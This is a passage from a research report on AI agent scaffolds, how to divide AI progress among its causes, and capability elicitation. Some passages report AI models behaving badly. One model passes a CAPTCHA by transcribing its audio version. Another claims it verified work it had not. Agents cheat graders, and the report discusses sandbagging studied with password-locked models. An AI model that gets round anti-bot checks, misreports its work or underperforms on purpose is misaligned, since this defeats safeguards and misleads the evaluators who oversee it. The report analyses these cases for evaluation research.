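| Median gain from subagents, 16 hard tasks | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Mean gain from a one-sentence prompt, 16 hard tasks | 6.7 | 0.8 | −1.5 |

They emphasise the fall from 8.8 to 2.8 points on the 16 hard tasks, and link it to single agents checking their own work for longer. The last row supports this. There, a prompt told a single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the prompt recovered most of the mean gain from subagents and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. It didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

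But the other rows don't show a steady decline. The median gain on the same 16 tasks rose before it fell, and on the ten of them that are hard tasks from the random sample, it rose with every generation. More than half of the 4.7-point gain on random tasks came from one task. Identical runs varied by 7 points, so samples this small can't establish a trend in either direction. The safer conclusion is that subagents added little on typical tasks, at about three times the cost.

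The gains from the prompt and the subagents probably overlap, since both get the agent to check more. Lyu and colleagues didn't test both together, which is the fourth version a factorial test would need.

An enhancement such as subagents can help a model, weak or strong, only if the model uses it. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 delegated work to subagents on difficult tasks, but Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did on the two tasks tried, although the prompt allowed it.

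### Models small enough for a laptop

Small models should give the clearest evidence that scaffolds compensate for a model's weakness. Wang and Huang tested their Mingbird scaffold and four others on 18 tasks, using models with 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird had the highest average score at every size. Its lead over goose, the rival they chose in advance, was 0.51, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.25 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

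These leads don't form a trend, and other measures point in opposite directions. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds went from 0.65 at the smallest size to 0.78 at the largest. Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Wang and Huang trace the conflict to features of the test:

- Most of the Qwen models' runs in mini-SWE-agent ended because the model kept breaking its format rules. It stayed near the bottom while the others improved, which widened the gap.
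- At 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, which left Mingbird less room to lead.
- The 3.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family, so changes at that size may have nothing to do with size.

A sound test of the trend would need tasks on which the strongest model can't get a perfect score, scaffolds that every model can use, and at least two model families at each size.

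Tests of the individual safeguards are more informative. The smallest model often repeated a failing command. In the pi scaffold, it sent the same request to list a directory 274 times, until the errors filled its context. Mingbird blocks repeated calls, and turning off that rule lowered the smallest model's average by 0.41. Individual scores also varied a lot when an unchanged setup was rerun, but on eight tasks the model produced a required file only with the rule on, and no task showed the reverse.

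Mingbird's checks before it accepts a finished task mattered less. Turning them off lowered the score by about 0.1 at the two smallest model sizes, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and didn't change it at the two largest. That fits the idea that such safeguards help less as models get stronger, but the 4.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.98 with or without the checks, so there was almost no room for them to improve its score.

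The two accounts may describe different parts of the same curve. A model that is too weak can't operate a complicated scaffold, a better one gains from it, and a still better one no longer needs it. The DeepSeek results on issue repair fit this pattern. On harder tasks, gains would peak with stronger models, which would explain why the newest models benefit on ProgramBench but hardly at all on issue repair. How strong a model must be to benefit would also depend on the scaffold, since Mingbird helped models that could barely work in others. If this is right, OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench should shrink with future models.

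### How a gain moves from the scaffold into the model

Training can also remove the need for part of a scaffold. Suppose a scaffold tells the model to run a project's tests before it submits a patch, and a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model in that scaffold. Attempts that include a test run succeed more often, so training makes test runs more likely, and eventually the model may run the tests without the instruction. A later fixed-model comparison would then show no gain from the instruction, because that gain would already be part of the plain model's score.

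Chain of thought began as a prompting technique and was later trained into reasoning models, and the same seems to be happening with agent scaffolding. One sign is that GPT-6.1 Sol spends longer checking its own work. In runs of many hours, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent typically wrote its whole program in one file, while a GPT-6.1 Sol agent divided it into about 21 files, closer to what subagents produced. GPT-6 Astra sets time limits on most of its own commands when the scaffold doesn't. Training inside scaffolds is a likely explanation for these habits, but OpenAI hasn't said how it trained them.

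In Polar's experiments, training helped far more in an unfamiliar scaffold than in the model's own, which is more direct evidence that models can learn to work with a scaffold. But what a model learns may not carry over to other tools. Li and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when the available tools changed.

Some functions have to stay in the scaffold, because a model can learn when to run a test but other software has to execute it. In other cases, the scaffold can't supply what the model lacks. The OpenJiuwen scaffold asks a model to recheck every requirement before finishing, and it made this request on 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. The request didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read. Of Kimi's 45 failures in OpenJiuwen, 35 ended with Kimi reporting that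 it had verified everything. In one, it had compared its output with the wrong video frame, and it repeated the same comparison when asked to check again. Since a reminder to check doesn't help a model that trusts a bad test, Li and colleagues suggest training models to choose better tests.

Training on successful runs can also teach behaviour that a developer doesn't want. On one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In two scaffolds the run ended there and scored zero. Another scaffold, OpenJiuwen, twice sent a standard message to continue, and the model then transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and finished the task. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring run for training would teach the model to get around such checks without being told to.

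Combining CEGs can count the same gain twice when a model has already absorbed an enhancement. Chain of thought had a CEG of about 9 for PaLM on grade-school mathematics, but a reasoning model works step by step by default. Multiplying that model's own gain by 9 would count that benefit again.

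## How to divide AI progress between scale, algorithms and post-training

Forecasters usually divide up AI progress by starting from effective compute E, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

$$E=C\times A$$

Because the two factors multiply, their contributions add up only in logarithms. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, compute's share of the growth is

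$$\frac{\ln c}{\ln c+\ln a}$$

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and compute accounts for ln 5/ln 15, or 59%, of that growth on a log scale. Compute's share falls to 47% if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and to 28% if it grows 60-fold.

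The growth rates for compute and efficiency should describe the same models. The largest training runs haven't always produced the best models, and Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, compute's share of progress is at most 20% rather than 47%.

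The 28% figure has a different problem. It relies on 60, which is an estimate of the catch-up rate, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The formula needs a frontier rate, which measures how much more the best developers can get from a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on the answers of the model it is trying to match, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best model with less compute, but it can't turn another $10^{25}$ FLOP into a better one. Before using a catch-up rate in the formula, an analyst would have to remove the part that depends on a stronger model already existing.

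### Estimates of efficiency growth

The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2024 study, which Ho summarises in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study fitted an equation to the size, training data, release date and text-prediction accuracy of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. According to MIT CSAIL, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about threefold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the study, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold over the whole period and compute rose about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for about 62% of the combined increase.

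The study provides almost no evidence about post-training because it covered only pretraining, and post-training mostly improves how a model answers questions or does tasks, not how well it predicts ordinary text. The equation also relied on the assumption that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI accepts that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

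Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$\text{capability}=k\ln C+b$$

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of algorithms and data. Models in one family share a training recipe, so comparing different sizes gives k, which averaged 0.168 across three Llama families of four models each. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, a year.

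The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the factor fell to 2.7. That method overstates k, because models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms.

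These results can also be used to estimate the share of progress that came from better algorithms and data, without an outside figure for compute growth. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data contributed about 0.3 of that, or 54%. But the estimate of their contribution ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share ranges from 18% to 91%.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about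 60-fold, with rates for single thresholds ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Overall, Scher expects catch-up progress of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on two models that used a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. Two others remain: developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, which the method doesn't count. Even so, Shah agrees that a threefold rate is too low for catch-up.

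The catch-up rate doesn't belong in the formula because it implies too much growth. Multiplying its 60-fold efficiency gain by fivefold compute growth would make effective compute grow 300-fold a year. With the average slope from the Llama families, a rise of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to only about 26-fold growth, and the faster pace since early 2024 corresponds to about 60-fold. Recent growth could reach 300-fold only with the Llama 3.1 slope, which is doubtful.

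In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that training efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It based this judgement on earlier estimates, none of which fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the growth of effective compute, which combines compute and efficiency, at about tenfold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would leave only a factor of 2 for efficiency.

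The last column assumes fivefold compute growth.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Post-training | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | About 3 (1.5 to 64 with updated data) | Excluded | 59% (28–80%) |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 (1 to 50) | Partly included | 47% (29–100%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 10 (2 to 50) | Included | 41% (29–70%) |
| Scher | 16 to 60, for catch-up | Included | Not meaningful |

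### Gains that depend on scale, and gains from data

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the gains from known innovations. In small experiments, supplemented by published estimates, they found a total of less than 100-fold. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the total rose to 3,360-fold. Two changes, whose gains both grow with compute, made up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction to how developers split compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7.

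So part of what looks like steady invention may come from two changes that became more valuable as budgets grew. But Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It also covers only pretraining up to 2023.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses this to object to the threefold figure. If Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, the 2024 study's method would show tenfold algorithmic progress even if nobody had improved the algorithms in between. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better core learning algorithms have raised training efficiency about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

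One commenter replied that the method could in principle avoid this mistake, because the dataset includes later models of different sizes. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the equation should show no progress. But compute and release date are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects with this data. Another commenter listed many techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. Gundlach answered that most of them came after the study period. Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert, raised his guess from 3–5x to 10x after such comments.

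Byrnes also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would grow 16,000-fold in seven years. Some readers took Amodei to mean only the current rate, but Byrnes suspects double counting. If a developer buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40% before engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, on top of the growth in chips, would count part of the new hardware twice. A commenter's figures are consistent with this concern. Large training runs used 30% of peak capacity in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024, so years of engineering mostly kept utilisation from falling.

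Better data is another large part of the efficiency term. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers train newer models on text chosen to teach the skills they care about. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than the newer Qwen3, but no benchmark tests this. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from training on more relevant text with the same compute.

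Byrnes uses nanochat, a small recent model, as an example. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. On a logarithmic scale, data would account for 33% of the saving and learning algorithms for 25%. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show little more than that such a split is possible.

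Distillation makes the accounting harder because the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Only a developer who already has the teacher gets that saving, because one starting from nothing would have to train both models.

### Ways to isolate post-training

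Byrnes puts reinforcement learning and long reasoning among changes that aren't "really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter disagreed, because a small model with these methods can match a larger one without them. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures this comparison, so the commenter is right about benchmarks where plain models improve with scale. Byrnes is right about tasks that no plain model can do at any size, because the CEG is undefined for them.

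Where the CEG exists, it can enter the accounts as a third factor, P:

$$E=C\times A\times P$$

Here A covers pretraining only. P measures how much post-training adds to a model at one date, so post-training's contribution to progress is the growth in P. If post-training was worth ten times the compute in both 2024 and 2026, it contributed nothing to progress between those years, even though the models in both years depended on it. If P instead rose from 5 to 50, post-training contributed tenfold growth over the two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

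The most direct way to estimate P is to compare a base model with its own post-trained version, since both had the same pretraining. But a base model may fail a question because it doesn't follow the instructions, which makes the estimate too large unless the prompt includes examples. The estimate can also be too large because the post-trained version may write much longer answers. It can be too small if the pretraining data contains instructions or reasoning written by an earlier post-trained model, as with phi-4, because the base model then already has part of the benefit of post-training.

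Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later and used about a tenth of the training compute. The base models scored about the same, so better pretraining methods and data had made up for the tenfold cut in compute. After post-training, the newer model was clearly better.

In this case it is fair to attribute nearly all the net improvement to what came after pretraining. That includes longer reasoning, and the newer model was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens. The base and post-trained models were also tested on different benchmarks, so there is no common scale on which to calculate P. But pretraining explains how Qwen matched its older base model with a tenth of the compute.

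Comparing successive releases built on the same base would show the growth of P directly. Outsiders seldom know whether the base is the same, which is the main weakness of Epoch AI's estimate of about 10 for reasoning training. Even when the base is known, it may already include gains from earlier post-training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, had learned from an earlier reasoning model, so comparing R1 with V3 credits pretraining with some of those gains.

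A later release may be better because the developer spent more compute on reinforcement learning or because the method improved. An analyst who divides progress into scale and algorithms would count the first gain as scale and the second as algorithms, while one who divides it into pretraining and post-training would count both as post-training. A three-way division into scale, algorithms and post-training mixes these classifications, so an analyst has to decide where post-training compute belongs before calculating any shares.

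GPT-5 is the best-known case of a model that improved without a larger training run. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. In a simplified example, OpenAI could have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

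The share formula works badly when compute falls. Suppose GPT-5 used half the compute of GPT-4.5 but had twice the effective compute. Efficiency must then have risen fourfold, which gives compute a share of −100% and efficiency a share of 200%. The arithmetic is correct, but shares ordinarily lie between 0% and 100%.

We also can't tell from the comparison how much post-training contributed. The tenfold saving in the example is Epoch AI's rough estimate from limited data about reasoning models, not a measurement of GPT-5. OpenAI may also have improved its pretraining data or used a larger model to generate some of it. Beyond the final training run, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

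Another approach is to check whether progress speeds up when a new kind of post-training arrives. In the data of Ho and colleagues, frontier progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year around April 2024. If reasoning training caused the whole increase, it would account for 49% of progress since then. But the increase began about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

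### How the order of the factors changes the shares

Scale and post-training interact, so even better measurements wouldn't fully determine how much each contributed to progress. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Suppose post-training does nothing for a small model but is worth ten times the compute for a model trained with 100 times as much. In units of the small plain model's compute, effective compute is:

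| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times the compute | 100 | 1,000 |

The total gain is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. If the analyst adds compute first, compute contributes two orders of magnitude and post-training contributes one, so post-training's share is 33%. If the analyst adds post-training first, it contributes nothing and compute's share is 100%. Both calculations are valid, because the last factor of ten requires both the extra compute and the post-training.

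One convention is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, known in economics as the Shapley value. Post-training's share is then 17%. This method treats the factors equally and makes the shares add up to 100%, but the 17% still depends on the rule chosen for splitting the joint gain. Adding a third factor, such as better data, raises the number of possible orders from two to six. It also requires estimates for combinations that nobody has trained, such as a very large model with 2019 data and 2026 post-training.

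The formula at the start of this section avoids the problem only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from switching to Transformers vary with scale. Researchers haven't tested post-training gains as systematically.

### Which claims about post-training can be defended

Current evidence doesn't support a single percentage for all AI progress. With fivefold compute growth, Epoch AI's interval for efficiency implies that everything other than compute accounts for 30% to 71% of progress. That share includes post-training, architecture, data and distillation, and none of the estimates separates post-training from the rest.

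A claim about particular models can be defended if it specifies the models, the benchmark, the baseline and the order in which the factors are counted. An example is "Post-training accounted for 40% of the growth in effective compute between these two releases on this mathematics test, counting compute first." Anyone making such a claim should also report whether the later model used more inference compute and where they counted the compute used for post-training.

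The share of progress credited to post-training also depends on the period measured, especially when a gain happens only once. Suppose effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and reasoning training contributes a single tenfold gain to that total. On a log scale, the gain accounts for 59% of progress over one year, 29% over two years and 20% over three. A forecaster who measured the share in the year reasoning models arrived and applied it to later years would be predicting another tenfold gain every year.

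Saying what would have happened without post-training is often better than giving a percentage. For example, a report could say, "Without reasoning training, this model would have needed about ten times the training compute to reach the same score." This avoids dividing up a joint gain. The estimate may still be uncertain, but a developer could check it by training a larger model without reasoning training.

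## How to find out what a given model can do

Passing a fair test shows that a model can do the task in that setup. Failing is weaker evidence, because the model may have lacked a tool, run out of tokens or put the right answer in the wrong format. Apart from sampling error, a test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do under the same limits with a better setup. Evaluators can narrow the elicitation gap but can hardly prove that they have closed it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

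The bound on what a model can do also depends on who is using it. A chat user can only change the prompt, someone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and a government can pay for far more tokens than a hobbyist. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute therefore relates its results to the skills and resources of different malicious actors.

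A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training or looked them up during the test, as many agents did in Liu and Han's audit. METR (2024), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tells evaluators to exclude a task only if they find specific signs of memorisation, not just because the score is high. These signs include a long verbatim quote from a known solution, or a finished program written straight out when the task normally takes a lot of debugging.

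A grader can also accept wrong answers, and an agent may find a way to make it do so. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and suggests using AI tools to search the transcripts. Tuning a scaffold to the test tasks also inflates the score, as does using help that a real user wouldn't have. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, using the reference answer to pick the best of three runs added 4.5 points. Without the reference answer, combining the same three runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5.

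### An elicitation procedure

METR published its elicitation guidelines with an example evaluation protocol, and AISI has its own checklist. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them, but NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still refers people who test agents to the protocol. The two sets of advice fit together roughly as follows.

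1. Write down the claim to test, the baseline and the planned analysis, then run a small pilot. AISI's checklist asks for all of these. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering such plans in advance.

2. Separate the development tasks from the test tasks. METR suggests using its public tasks for development and its private ones for the test. A team that fine-tunes needs further tasks for training.

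3. Build a competent basic setup. METR's minimum is some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, a command line, room to reason, and a way to handle tasks that outgrow the model's context. If a new model follows formats or uses tools worse than its predecessors did, the setup probably needs more work.

4. Run the development tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause.

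5. Fix the most important causes and run the tasks again. METR's stopping rule requires a fix for every failure that has nothing to do with ability. The team must also have dealt with all other major types, or with the top five if new types keep appearing.

6. Raise the token budget until the development score levels off.

7. Freeze the setup, run the test tasks and read every run that fell short of full marks.

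8. Apply the same procedure to a well-understood model and check that the score is plausible. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the setup may be overfitted.

Step 4 takes the most judgement. METR sorts failures by whether an easy fix exists and whether the fix would work on other tasks.

| Type of failure | Example | During development | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
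| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses; it submits early with most of its budget left | Fix | Fix and rerun, continue from that point, or count as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix | Leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix without overfitting, or decide to correct it everywhere | Leave, unless the team decided to correct it everywhere |

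Counting spurious failures as successes is quick but can overstate the agent's ability. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 test tasks, and 20 of its failures come from a bug. Counting all 20 as successes gives 70%. If the team fixes the bug and the agent then passes 11 of the 20, the score is 61%. The 70% figure is useful as an upper bound on the score after the fix, but only the 61% reflects what the agent did. In its notes on the guidelines, METR acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

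A developer who wants a low score could also game the evaluation by excluding successes, so METR treats a score that falls significantly after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure is real, or is one the team tried and failed to fix.

Under the example protocol from METR (2024), a team can stop altogether when another team could not "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance. The team doesn't have to prove that no better setup exists, because somebody who tries a hundred ideas may get lucky with one. METR intended the protocol to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars.

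### How token limits change scores

Until recently, a larger token budget often did little for agents, because they lost track of their work or repeated their mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger budgets began to help on hacking tasks with models released from about November 2025. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens and used compaction to keep long runs going. The models solved around 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million limit would have wrongly counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

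McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI extended this to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task in each of two conditions, and added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five benchmarks. Published tests usually allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 16,000 on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

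| Test | Change in token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 10 to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved for the first time |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro | 1 to 10 million | Scores about 25% higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 to 5 million | Scores about 22% higher |
| HealthBench | Up to 10 million | No gain beyond the usual limits |

The last three rows come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In *InfoOrgBench*, a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and also had no measurable effect on the score (a change of −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7). That is a small increase in tokens, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from using ten times as many.

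McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, they told the model whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. Repeated submission improved scores on all five main benchmarks, and feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Feedback on whether an attempt succeeded is realistic for some hacking tasks, where an agent can tell that it has broken in. Someone who asks a hard factual question can't tell the model whether its answer is right, so a score with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam is closer to pass@k than to the accuracy that person would get.

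Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Low token limits can therefore make progress look slower than it is. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for frontier models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models from the past year, task length also grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. At that ratio, a task length that doubles every 4 months at the lower limit would double every 2.5 months at the higher one.

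The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite in May 2026 took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate probably relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task.

AISI says that the 2.5-million limit understates what models can do, but keeps it for its long-running trend because without it the best models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. A low limit is reasonable for comparing models over time with the same test, but a poor choice for finding out what the newest model can do.

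Low token limits affect long tasks most, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. The Last Ones, an AISI test, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on such attacks by up to 59%, and that scores were still rising at 100 million.

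Under METR's rule, an agent's limit should allow compute worth at least twice the human labour the task would take. If a task would take an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the agent should get at least $4,000 of compute. AISI's hacking attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even AISI's large budgets are modest by METR's standard for long tasks.

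### Reading a curve that has not levelled off

On AISI's hacking tasks, the success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget over the range tested, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would give 35%, and reaching 50% would take roughly 660 million. The estimate for 100 million is a modest extrapolation, but the one for 660 million assumes that tokens remain the only limit on the model through a thirteenfold increase from 50 million, which no data supports.

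In this case, the evaluator should report 30% as a lower bound, together with the budget and the slope. On a graph with a linear token axis, the curve can seem to flatten even though each doubling of tokens adds as much as before. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, but going from 48 to 50 million adds only 0.3. A logarithmic axis avoids this apparent flattening.

A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to ability. McFadyen and colleagues cite turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long transcripts. The evaluator should therefore check how the failed runs ended. If many hit a limit, the evaluator should raise or remove it and repeat those runs. If most ended with a confident wrong answer and plenty of tokens left, a higher limit alone won't help, though a prompt to try another approach might.

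Evaluators often draw the whole curve of success rate against budget from one set of long runs by recording when each success came. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) warns that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. An agent that knows it has 2 million tokens may choose a quicker method than one with 50 million. Estimating small-budget results from long runs could therefore understate what the model can do, although METR doesn't know by how much.

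Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the hacking tests, uses cost per success to judge whether a hacking task is economically feasible. This cost usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that won't succeed. AISI suggests setting the budget where cost per success is lowest to avoid overspending.

That works for someone who wants cheap successes, but it can stop too early for someone who wants to know what the model can do. Suppose attempts cost $4 on average with a small budget and succeed 20% of the time, and cost $10 with a large one and succeed 30% of the time. The small budget is better value, at $20 per success against $33, but the model succeeds ten percentage points more often with the large one. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which are closer to what a safety evaluation needs. It finds them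 by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks.

If performance doesn't plateau at any affordable budget, comparing the agent with people can make the result easier to use. METR's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. For example, if an agent does better than an engineer when each can spend $100, equally well at $800, and worse at $5,000, its horizon is $800. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

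Using more tokens per attempt usually means making fewer attempts, so rare successes are easy to miss. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain. In an evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the trials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool for this. Evaluators could use the tokens saved for longer runs.

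### Testing elicitation on a known answer

Evaluators normally can't measure how much of a model's ability an elicitation procedure missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose true ability they knew. They trained each model to give strong answers if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the strong answers without the password. These models also stand in for ones that deliberately underperform on tests.

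The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered coding, competition mathematics, MMLU and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good solutions | Most of the hidden performance, often from one example; MMLU took a few hundred | Explanations of faulty code stayed well below the level with the password |
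| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions | Part of it | More examples didn't close the gap |
| Fine-tuning on good solutions from one subject | Usually as much as with examples from all subjects, even if each subject had its own password | Varied by subject on MMLU; worked poorly if the examples came from a subject that wasn't locked |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | Most of it in coding and explaining faults | Did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct answer |

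By Donoway and colleagues' reasoning, a jump in performance after a single demonstration is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. MMLU took more demonstrations, probably because its multiple-choice answers are only letters, which give the model much less information than full solutions do.

Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result for weaker demonstrations limits what one can conclude from some real evaluations. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators may have only weaker demonstrations to use once a model surpasses the people and models that could demonstrate the task.

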